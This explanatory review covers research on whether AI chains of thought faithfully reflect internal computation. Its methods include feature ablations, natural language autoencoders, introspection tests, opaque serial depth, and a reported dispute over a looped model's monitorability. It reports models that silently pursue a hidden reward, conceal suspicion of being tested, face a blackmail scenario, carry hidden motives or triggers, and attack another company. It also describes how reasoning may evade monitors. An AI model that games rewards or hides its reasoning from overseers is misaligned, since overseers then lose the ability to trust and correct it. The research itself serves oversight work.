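Probes for the answer do not show which concepts led to it. In *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) looked for these concepts by copying sparse-autoencoder features from one run to another. They gave school mathematics problems to two Pythia models, with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters, once with three worked solutions before the problem and once with only the problem. They took the 20 features whose activity differed most between the two runs and copied their values from the run with worked solutions into the run without. This consistently made the correct answer more likely in the larger model, but the effect in the smaller one varied widely and was often harmful.

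The experiment by Chen and colleagues does not establish their conclusion that written reasoning makes large models more faithful. In the larger model, randomly chosen features often worked better than the top-ranked ones, and in one example the model's confidence score improved from 1.2 to 4.3. They infer that the useful information is spread over many features. If so, the benefit can't be credited to any particular concept. The swapped activations came from an early layer at the last token of the input, so the swap may have transferred the effect of seeing worked examples more than any reasoning by the model. They also trained a separate autoencoder for each kind of prompt, and features from separately trained autoencoders often don't match.

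Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, followed a single concept, safety, through the chains of Qwen 3-4B. They collected pairs of similar requests for music playlists, one acceptable and one hateful or harmful. The difference between the average activations on the two groups gave them a safety direction v. For each reasoning step s, they averaged the activations over its tokens to get h_s and calculated

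α_s = cos(h_s, v).

Li and colleagues call the sequence of these values of α a Concept Walk. Near the middle of each chain, they inserted a flawed step, such as the claim that musical preferences are subjective and a playlist celebrating fascism is therefore fine. When this step didn't change the model's decision, α moved briefly and then returned to its earlier course, and they regard the written reasoning in these cases as decorative. When the step did change the decision, α stayed displaced for many steps, and they regard the written reasoning as part of the computation.

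The lasting shift is weaker evidence than it seems. Li and colleagues selected those cases because the decision had changed, and the model also wrote different sentences after the insertion, which would change its activations anyway. The brief shift is more informative because it shows that a written step can affect the model's activations and that the effect can then disappear. Li and colleagues also note that they measured the direction with reasoning switched off, and that it may partly track refusal instead of safety.

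The most careful of these tests is from September 2026. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, ran five models of up to 9 billion parameters on four sets of reasoning questions, once with a direct answer and once with a chain of thought. They passed the activations at the answer position through the same autoencoder in both runs, so the features were comparable. Let S be the set of features active in both runs, and r the activation in the direct run. They removed the shared features,

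r′ = r − Σ_{i in S} fᵢ dᵢ,

where fᵢ is the activity of feature i and dᵢ its direction, and measured the fall in the probability of the model's answer ŷ:

Δp = P(ŷ | r) − P(ŷ | r′).

Removing the shared features lowered the probability substantially. Removing the same number of other active features had almost no effect, even when the researchers matched the size of the change. For Qwen3-8B on one set of logic questions, the shared features accounted for 96% of the effect of removing every active feature. The shared features mattered about as much in the run with the chain of thought.

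Overlap alone was a poor predictor of Δp, since examples with above-median overlap were only 8% more likely than average to have an above-median Δp. The effect also varied by layer, usually peaking in the middle-to-late layers. In Llama-3.1-8B it differed by as much as 0.3 between neighbouring layers, so a single figure for a model can hide large differences between its layers.

A high Δp shows that the direct answer depends on features that are also active after the chain of thought. Wang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the chain is faithful, but Δp could also be high when the chain omits the real reason for the answer. For example, a model biased towards (A) might choose it both with and without reasoning. The features that carry the bias could be active in both runs and essential to both answers, even if the text never mentioned the bias. The study also excludes questions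 on which the chain changed the model's answer.

In the examples Wang and colleagues examined, some features with a large effect had no counterpart in the chain of thought, and parts of the chain of thought matched none of the most active features. In one example, Gemma-2-9B answered a question about the decline of Chinese folk art. An early feature responded to Chinese names in Latin script, and a later one to formal text and translations from Chinese into English. In its chain of thought, the model discussed the crisis in folk art and eliminated the other options, but did not mention translation. A reader may not need to know about a translation feature, but a chain of thought could omit an important feature in the same way.

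### Features that people can name

All these comparisons rely on human concepts at some point. Li and colleagues started from people's idea of an unsafe request. Their method, like any probe trained on labelled examples, can't reveal a concept that nobody has thought of. Kantamneni and Tegmark found strong repetition in the data every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, but they included the period of 100 partly because people count in tens.

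Lindsey and colleagues published only cases where their method worked, which introduces a similar bias. If Claude handles a prompt with unfamiliar concepts, the resulting graph would probably be hard for people to read, so it would be less likely to be published. It would therefore be circular to conclude from the published cases that Claude thinks in human concepts. The cases where the method failed are not evidence of unfamiliar concepts either, because the method also misses other things, including how attention patterns form.

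A feature's label can also be a poor predictor of when the feature is active. Chen and colleagues had a language model describe features and then predict their activity from the descriptions. For the larger Pythia model with worked solutions, the average correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.056, where 1 would be perfect. They report this as an improvement on −0.013 without worked solutions, but descriptions that predict so little are very weak evidence of which concepts the model used.

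Some causal tests don't require naming the concepts a model uses. Copying a whole activation transfers everything in it, including what no one can describe, so its effect provides a standard for judging an account that does name concepts. The helix recovers 86% of that effect for addition but only 66% for multiplication by 1.5. The shortfall is only a rough indication of how much the account misses, because the effects do not simply add up, and on odd and even numbers the helix did slightly better than the whole activation.

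The ablation by Wang and colleagues also partly avoids the problem. They selected features for being active in both runs and described them only later, so a feature that nobody could name would still count towards Δp. However, the test would miss anything the autoencoder had failed to learn, because the ablation would leave it in the activation. When they ask whether the chain of thought mentions a feature, somebody still has to describe that feature in words first.

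Probes for the answer also avoid human categories, because they are trained on the model's own later decision. They should therefore work equally well on a model whose concepts are entirely unlike human ones. They can show that a decision came before the argument for it, but they cannot identify the real reason for the decision.

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, do without features altogether. They change the text and measure how the probability of the original answer responds. If p is that probability with the chain of thought and p₀ the probability without it, they define

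necessity = (log p − log p₀) / −(log p + log p₀).

If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1 without the chain, necessity is 0.91, and if it doesn't fall, necessity is zero. Two similar measures replace the chain, one with a paraphrase and the other with a chain from an unrelated task. To validate the measures, Liu and colleagues trained versions of an open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, with known defects. One version saw the answer before it reasoned, another wrote in a code, and a third wrote reasoning that belonged to a different puzzle. They report that the measures distinguish these defects. But the measures, like truncation tests, cannot rule out that an unnamed category determined what the model wrote.

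A researcher can also refute an explanation without naming the true process. Claude's account of carrying the 1 implies that replacing 6 + 9 with 1 + 2 in the activations would produce 83. Any other result would count against that account, even if nobody understood how Claude finds the tens digit. The researcher would still have to find the part of the activations that holds 6 + 9, which is possible in this example because a feature with a human label represents it.

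## Translating internal activations into words

Feature labels are usually only a few words long. Newer methods train a language model to describe a whole activation in sentences, without giving it a list of concepts to choose from. If the descriptions were accurate and complete, readers could check a chain of thought against them. The methods also bear on the more basic question of how much of a model's internal state human language can express.

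### From an activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description of it, up to a few hundred tokens long. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces a list of numbers. If those numbers are close to the original activation, the description must have carried information about it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to three Claude models.

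A fresh copy of the model cannot interpret an activation in its prompt, so training begins with imitation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut off passages of text at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" there. They trained the verbalizer to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. They then trained both parts together to reduce the average of

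‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where h is the activation, z the description and AR(z) the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns from its errors directly, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for a smaller error.

They report quality as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The score was about 0.3–0.4 after the imitation stage and rose to 0.6–0.8 with joint training. Even at 0.7, the typical error is √0.3, or about 55%, of the typical distance between an activation and the average.

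### From a rabbit to a mouse

To test whether the descriptions capture something Claude uses, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the line break, the description of Claude Opus 4.6's activation repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two reconstructions gave them a direction,

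Δ = AR(edited description) − AR(original description),

which they added to Claude's activation at the line break. With a strong enough push, Claude stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

Adding a direction built from the word "mouse" might make "mouse" more likely in any context. A second experiment avoids this problem. Claude had to give a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered with the difference between the two versions, Claude gave odd numbers much more often. The edit involved no numbers, so the description seems to have captured something that influenced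 the choice. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it on the public version of the model.

The descriptions also suggested that Claude suspected it was in a test more often than it said so. In one test, Claude had the chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. It declined without mentioning any suspicion, but a description of its activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), descriptions showed signs of such suspicion in 16% of runs in a test of destructive coding and 26% of problems in a programming benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations.

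Nobody can observe directly whether Claude suspected a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed as expected. It generally fell when they made test prompts more realistic. It also rose when they steered Claude's activations towards the idea of being tested and fell when they steered them away. These results support the general finding but not the exact percentages, because a run counted as showing suspicion if any one of 50 sampled descriptions did. In the blackmail test, the measure was lower than the rate at which Claude wrote that it suspected a test. Even descriptions of tokens next to those written suspicions did not mention them.

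### Good reconstruction from false descriptions

The training objective doesn't require descriptions to be true or even readable. In early runs without the imitation stage, some verbalizers produced garbled text while their reconstruction scores rose.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, proves that no reconstruction score can establish what the words mean. Suppose π is a rule that exchanges "cat" and "dog" wherever they appear. Let a new verbalizer apply π to everything the old one, AV, would have written, and let a new reconstructor undo π before it reads. Then

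AR′(AV′(h)) = AR(π⁻¹(π(AV(h)))) = AR(AV(h)),

so every score stays the same, but a person reading the descriptions would now confuse cats with dogs. This is the Catalan program that adds 10 to every number, with words in place of numbers.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a code in the wording. Reconstruction worsened only slightly when they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French. As with chains of thought, a code in the content could survive such changes. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tests content more directly by reversing single claims and measuring how much reconstruction worsens. It describes cases in which reconstruction depends on the wording of a false claim.

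Descriptions often contain false claims. For example, a description of a passage about Korean history might name a king or source that the passage never mentions. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were accurate, compared with 28% of claims about people or things and 24% of claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that true claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens, and that deleting them damaged reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Both patterns were too noisy to show whether a single claim is true, so the researchers read descriptions for recurring themes and look for independent confirmation.

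*How robust are natural language autoencoders* also tests whether good reconstruction requires accurate text. For the imitation stage, the experimenters had Claude write false statements about each passage instead of its best guesses. After joint training on a small Qwen model, the autoencoder that started from falsehoods explained 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for the ordinary one, but only 0.7% of its claims were plausible, compared with 7.6%. The ordinary autoencoder's share of plausible claims had fallen from 21% during joint training, even as its reconstruction improved.

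One explanation is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly. An autoencoder trained to describe only the end of the passage reached 0.67. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave a reconstructor only the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no description, and it explained 0.64 of the variance. A description can therefore score fairly well by repeating the input, without conveying anything about what the model did with it.

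Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction rewards text for identifying an activation, whether or not the text describes it correctly. Denamganaï's experiments show the same gap. Judges who read descriptions of a Qwen model's activations were good at telling which conversation an activation came from, but much worse at choosing between a true account of the conversation and a fluent rival with one or two details changed, such as "copyright" for "trademark". On a scale where 0% means uninformative evidence and 100% means a perfect ranking, a language model judge scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for a Gemma model. When given the conversation itself, it scored 92% to 100%.

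Denamganaï also tested whether the descriptions reveal that a hint caused an answer. A linear probe could detect this in the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, even though it would have been easy to put into words. A chain of thought might omit a hint in the same way.

In a broader test, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026, *Would this change your answer?*) gave an AI agent a transcript and asked it whether a particular change to the prompt would alter the model's behaviour. For example, a Gemma model misread a function whose parameters were called "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 when they were renamed "a" and "b". Descriptions from natural language autoencoders did not help the agent predict such effects, and neither did sparse autoencoders. The descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the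 other in only 0.6% of the cases where the change altered the behaviour.

The descriptions can still be useful despite these failures. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess a writer's age group, native language or historical period. For almost every phrasing of the question, it guessed better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. The activations contained information that the model did not use when asked directly. Anthropic reports another test, in which AI auditors investigated a Claude model trained to have a hidden motive. They identified the motive 12–15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time without them. Descriptions seem more useful for suggesting what a model might be representing than for establishing why it gave an answer.

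### Asking an activation a question

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation inserted into its prompt. Researchers train it on questions whose answers they already know. For example, they give a model a hidden instruction, save its activations, and train the oracle to answer questions about the instruction. Unlike a verbalizer, an oracle can answer a question about one specific point, such as whether a model represents its prompt as a possible test.

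But the oracle can also use the question to guess the answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalizers into oracles, simple rewordings of a question changed the scores by about 10%. One oracle, asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers consider such inventions harder to spot than those of a verbalizer, which receives no question to base an explanation on.

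*Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that an oracle could barely predict whether a model was about to answer A or B, scoring 0.55 where guessing scores 0.5. On arithmetic problems, it made up answers regardless of the problem. The post also reports that the oracle recovered some information about nearby text. It identified the previous token in a chain of thought with a score of 0.45, compared with 0.20 for an ordinary language model given the same tokens. Activation oracles also failed to improve predictions in experiments by Karvonen and colleagues.

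### Models that report on their own states

A model could also describe its own activations, without a separate translator. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey (2025) tested this by adding the direction for a concept to a Claude model's activations and asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The concept appeared nowhere in the text, so a correct report had to depend on the activations. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time.

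*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* investigates which part of an activation makes such reports possible. For each token in the vocabulary, the researchers found the direction that makes a model more likely, on average across many contexts, to write that token now or later. An activation's J-space component is the part that a few of these directions can account for. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, the "soccer" direction was active before Claude answered. When they replaced that direction with the "rugby" direction, Claude reported rugby.

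They then split each concept's representation into its J-space component and the rest. The J-space component accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it put the new concept among Claude's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest. The J-space component never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in any activation.

Most of what the network represents therefore seems unavailable for this kind of report, though some of it still guides behaviour. In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Claude read a Spanish passage. Claude said the language was French when asked to name it, but wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. So a report can come from a real internal state and still be wrong about the state that controls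 another task.

This is less worrying for long reasoning than for automatic skills. When the researchers removed the J-space component altogether, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled facts from passages, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. So the intermediate results that a chain of thought most needs to include may be among the easier ones for the model to put into words. The model may still leave them out, and the researchers do not claim that all strategic reasoning passes through the J-space.

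Training can improve some kinds of self-report. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a change to the prompt would alter their own behaviour. The models improved on new cases, on prompts from a different source, and on the standard hint test, which they had not trained on. However, models may learn to make these predictions accurately without reading their own activations. Training models to give open-ended explanations had mixed results.

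### What the translation leaves out

Descriptions leave 20–40% of the variance unexplained for the Claude models, but this doesn't measure how much of a model's thinking can't be put into words. A reconstructor can explain 0.64 of the variance from 12 quoted tokens, so the explained variance is not all due to translated concepts, and the unexplained variance may include a great deal that people could describe.

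Some of the remainder may be noise that has no effect on later computation. Some may be detail, such as exact quantities or wording, that English could express but not in a few hundred tokens. The theorem on natural latents shows at most that a translation exists, not that it is short. Some of the remainder also comes from the translator. Reconstruction scores rose roughly with the logarithm of training time, so longer training would probably explain more of the remainder. Bazzani and Mossing add that longer training can also remove useful information from descriptions, because the verbalizer replaces it with information that helps reconstruction more.

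Variance is also a poor measure of importance. The J-space component is small but essential to multi-step reasoning, and a rarely used concept could determine an answer while adding almost nothing to the average error. A model's inability to report something also does not prove that people lack words for it. In an example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a model may be unable to state a hidden trigger for its bad behaviour, although other methods can detect the trigger.

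To look for concepts without words, researchers could examine the leftover itself,

r = h − AR(z).

If replacing the activation h with AR(z), its reconstruction from the description z, leaves the model's answer unchanged, the leftover r didn't matter to that answer. If the answer changes, a longer description might recover what was missing. The strongest candidates for untranslatable concepts would be leftovers that keep affecting answers however long the descriptions become, and that several independently trained translators all fail to capture. Reconstruction scores don't distinguish these cases, so the unexplained variance is not yet a measure of untranslatability.

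### New words for a model's concepts

If a model has a useful concept without a name, people could give it one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining words that people and models both learn. To teach a model such a word, researchers add a new token to its vocabulary and use examples of the concept to train only the list of numbers that represents the token. In their demonstrations, one new word controlled the length of a model's responses and another made the responses more varied.

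In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord, Geirhos and Kim extended the method to concepts such as flattery and incorrect answers. They also asked the model to define each new word in ordinary language. To check a definition, they put it into a prompt in place of the word and measured whether it produced the same behaviour. This test doesn't depend on whether the definition sounds right to people, and some definitions passed even though they used words that seemed unrelated to the concept. The researchers call these words machine-only synonyms, and they are direct evidence that a familiar word can affect a model in ways its dictionary meaning would not suggest.

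People already have concepts such as length and flattery, so these results mostly show that people can teach their concepts to a model. Teaching a model's concepts to people would require starting from something in the model's activations, as the chess study did when it taught people with puzzles. A coined word could then replace a long explanation in a chain of thought, but only if readers had learned the word and the model used it for the same concept in its own reasoning.

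## Reasoning that is never written down

A coined word can help readers only if the model writes it. In the multiplication example, concept mismatch mattered more when the model did more computation between written results. Over many unwritten steps, a model could also form unfamiliar categories from earlier unfamiliar ones, so explaining the last category would require explaining the earlier ones first.

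### Counting the steps between words

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use opaque serial depth to measure how much a model can compute between readable steps. It is the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through no human-readable step. They treat a network as a circuit of simple operations on one or two numbers, and count only operations that must run one after another. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of 3, because the circuit can add four pairs at once, then add the results in two pairs, then add the last two.

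For each readable point u in the computation, let D(u) be the longest path from the previous readable points to u, in the shallowest circuit that gives the same result. Then

opaque serial depth = the largest D(u) over all readable points u.

The circuit must also be of reasonable size, because otherwise a huge lookup table could replace the calculation. Nobody can search every possible circuit, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate the depth of one circuit, which gives an upper bound on the minimum depth.

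Their largest example is Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 62 layers. Of these, 52 read only nearby text and have a depth of 185 each. The other ten read the whole text and have a depth of 199 each at the maximum length of about 128,000 tokens. The stages before and after the layers add another 52, so the bound is

52 × 185 + 10 × 199 + 52 = 11,662.

The bounds for the three smaller models in the family are 4,490, 6,206 and 8,754. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 to the bound for the 27B model. Most of the operations are single additions or multiplications, so a depth of 11,662 doesn't mean that the model can make 11,662 inferences in one pass.

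Suppose this model writes a chain of thought of 100 tokens. The whole computation may be 100 times as deep as one pass, but the opaque serial depth is still 11,662, because every token is a readable point. Now suppose that the model passes activations from each run to the next for 100 steps, and that nobody can read them. The opaque serial depth becomes

100 × 11,662 = 1,166,200,

or about 1.17 million. Both versions do a similar amount of computation, but the second gives people nothing to read until the end.

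Depth matters because some problems need a long series of dependent steps. If widely believed conjectures in complexity theory are true, these problems include some forms of planning, so a shallow network should struggle to do much planning in one pass. But low depth doesn't make the text faithful, since the models biased towards (A) needed very little depth to follow the pattern in their examples.

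### Which steps count as readable

The calculation depends heavily on which points in the computation people can read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether someone can answer questions about the computation from a given point, or considering whether training gave that point a natural-language prior. Sheffield and colleagues, at Redwood Research, wanted a more specific rule that developers could apply before training a model. Under their rule, a point is readable only if pretraining taught the model to produce output there that people can understand, virtually every possible output got its meaning from that pretraining, and developers have not changed the model to treat the output as another kind of data.

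The two groups disagree about designs that feed a weighted blend of several possible next tokens back into the model instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the blends readable because they consist of ordinary tokens and the model's training is unchanged. They also cite a study in which only a few lines of reasoning in a blend mattered, though in principle a blend could carry a huge number at once. Sheffield and colleagues consider the blends opaque because such inputs did not appear in pretraining.

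The last condition in the Redwood rule excludes a hypothetical design that looks readable. After each pass, a natural language autoencoder would turn the model's activations into text, and before the next pass it would turn the text back into activations. The text would be in English, but the autoencoder would have been trained to reproduce activations, so the words could become an arbitrary code. The autoencoders that reconstructed activations well from false descriptions suggest this is a realistic worry.

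The Redwood rule is lenient in that it counts text as readable even if reinforcement learning has garbled it, so o3's "disclaim disclaim" would pass. The rule establishes that a model's words started with human meanings, but those meanings may have changed since. Sheffield and colleagues also recommend testing the chain of thought directly.

They also define a simple operation more broadly, as any function of two 32-bit numbers, so their depths are not comparable with those of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. For a standard transformer, their rough formula is

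depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d the length of an activation, S the number of tokens, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With the dimensions of Gemma 3 27B, this gives 62 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,332, less than half the other bound. By this measure, no open model that reasons in written text has a depth above 17,000.

### Three designs with longer unwritten reasoning

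In a continuous chain of thought, the model feeds its final activation back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. Meta's COCONUT is the best-known example. The natural-language prior might still apply if the activations stayed close to those for ordinary tokens, but if developers train them only to help solve problems, nothing ties them to human meanings.

Sheffield and colleagues also discuss the full-bandwidth transformer, which writes ordinary tokens and passes activations forward alongside them. This arrangement may be the most misleading for a reader, because the words could keep their usual meanings and form a sensible argument while the activations carried the reasoning that decided the answer.

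A looped transformer runs some or all of its layers several times before it writes each token. Two loops through all of Gemma's layers would raise its opaque serial depth to about 23,300. Looping doesn't necessarily make a model deeper than its predecessors, since 60 layers used twice have about the same depth as 120 separate layers. The natural-language prior still applies to every word the model writes, but not to the activations that pass between loops. One variant lets loops at different depths share their stored activations, and its opaque serial depth grows in proportion to text length. This makes it much more like a continuous chain of thought.

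The third design keeps separate tokens but gives up their human meanings. Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo trained models to reason in a reserved vocabulary, whose tokens start with no meaning from natural language. In a later post, they report that the models used much shorter sequences than when reasoning in words, lost little or no accuracy, and sometimes did better. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot yet monitor this reasoning in terms of human concepts. They can examine the numbers that represent each token, but find it hard to work out what a token does in context.

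Ramji and colleagues defend the method by arguing that ordinary chains of thought are not reliably faithful either, so people lose less than they might think by giving them up. They suggest using words wherever people need to read the reasoning. But unlike a row of reserved tokens, an unfaithful chain can still contain results that a reader can check, such as 282 + 1,410 = 1,692, even if it omits a hint the model used.

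The designs compare as follows for a network like Gemma 3 27B, if readers can interpret words but not activations or reserved tokens.

| Design | What one step passes to the next | Opaque serial depth over 100 steps | Natural-language prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | Words | 11,662 | Applies, though reinforcement learning may weaken it |
| Looped transformer, two loops | Words | About 23,300 | Applies to the words, but not between loops |
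| Continuous chain of thought | Activations | About 1.17 million | Absent if training rewards only usefulness |
| Reserved tokens | Tokens without human meanings | About 1.17 million | Absent |

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

These designs became a public issue in September 2026, when the technology publication *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, another name for looping, in its new model GPT-6 Astra. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) describes the method as covering only part of the model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network noted that investigators had relied heavily on chains of thought to reconstruct a July incident in which OpenAI models attacked the company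 Hugging Face. Several experts were less worried about Astra than about other developers copying the method and taking it further.

OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, expected chains of thought to become harder to monitor, but for reasons unrelated to architecture. Pachocki also co-wrote the 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues. As Constantin notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), that paper asked developers to evaluate and report how well people can monitor their models.

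Pachocki has said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but Astra could still be substantially deeper than the OpenAI models just before it. Sheffield and colleagues think those models may have been as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. At the recent rate, ordinary models would take years to grow that much deeper.

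Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, questions whether looping is related to hidden chains of thought. The doubt is reasonable, because a looped model writes its reasoning one token at a time, like any other model. Looping could reduce how much the model needs to write, but so could extra layers or better training.

OpenAI's system card, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, reports that Astra's chains of thought contain less of the information that would expose misconduct than those of earlier OpenAI models. One reason is that Astra writes fewer reasoning tokens. OpenAI attributes the decline to the model's greater capability, and denies that looping or direct training of the chain caused it. *astra is hard to monitor* doubts that capability is the whole explanation, because the decline is larger than earlier trends would predict. The post also quotes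 *An Alien Mind* (2026), in which Pachocki concedes that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring chains of thought is "progressively diminishing".

More reassuringly, when a task required written reasoning, OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal that reasoning in ordinary text about something else. So Astra does not seem to use the kind of private code that Levy and colleagues thought possible, at least for hard mathematics. But this finding covers only reasoning that Astra has to write down.

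### Better base models need fewer words

According to the same post, the UK AI Security Institute tested Astra with no written reasoning and estimated that it could solve mathematics problems that take people about 30 minutes. The guess in the post, based on Astra's general ability, had been five to nine minutes. The institute had little time for the test and warned that the estimate may be too high, because Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

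A person who works on a problem for 30 minutes would usually write down several intermediate results. A model that can keep these results in its activations may leave them out of its chain of thought, and readers then can't use them to check an unfamiliar method. Unwritten reasoning also weakens METR's encouraging result about complex clues. That result held for clues that a model could not use without a chain of thought, and there are fewer such clues as unwritten reasoning improves.

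OpenAI later linked this ability to the quality of the base model, which is the model after pretraining and before any training to reason. The usual measure of that quality is perplexity. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th token of a text that it has not seen, then over N tokens

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log pᵢ).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes perplexity as a shared measure of progress, on the view that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict or compress a very large body of data.

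OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that lower perplexity and some architectural changes improve a model's reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can instead make a model better at controlling what its chain of thought contains. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies, but concludes that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. The architectural finding is consistent with OpenAI's statement about Astra, because a change can have an effect in general and still explain little of one model's decline. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) also finds a strong correlation between perplexity and unwritten reasoning, and wants every leading developer to publish both.

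A correlation across models could have other causes, since newer models differ from older ones in many ways. But a direct link is plausible, because the training that teaches a model what people mean by their words may also teach it to calculate without writing out the steps. People often write an answer without showing their work, and a model can reliably predict the token after "47 × 36 =" only by multiplying in a single pass.

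*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) observes that OpenAI's perplexity figures barely changed in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then improved sharply from GPT-5.3 onward. This suggests that progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came mostly from later stages of training, including training to reason in text, whereas OpenAI's newer base models can do more before they write anything. However, the figures come from a small amount of data, and one critic suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured perplexity.

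Developers could reverse the change by choosing another architecture if looping caused most of it. If better prediction was the cause, the change should occur at any developer whose base models improve, even at a constant opaque serial depth, because that depth limits how many unwritten steps a model can chain together but not how well it uses them. The evidence so far suggests that prediction played a large role. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than the UK AI Security Institute had expected.

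Developers may still be able to train models to write more of their reasoning down. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought C for being informative about the model's own output Y. The standard measure of this is mutual information,

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C),

which is the uncertainty about the output minus the uncertainty that remains after someone reads the chain. They tried the method on three models whose chains had become less informative for different reasons, such as training to shorten them, and it improved all three. In models with undamaged chains, it made the text more relevant to the final answer.

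A chain of thought can have high mutual information with the answer without being faithful. A biased argument for (A) is highly informative about the answer, and the Catalan record with 10 added to every number is exactly as informative as the correct one. Training of this kind can make a model more likely to write down a step it could have taken silently, but its words for that step would still have to get their meanings from the natural-language prior.
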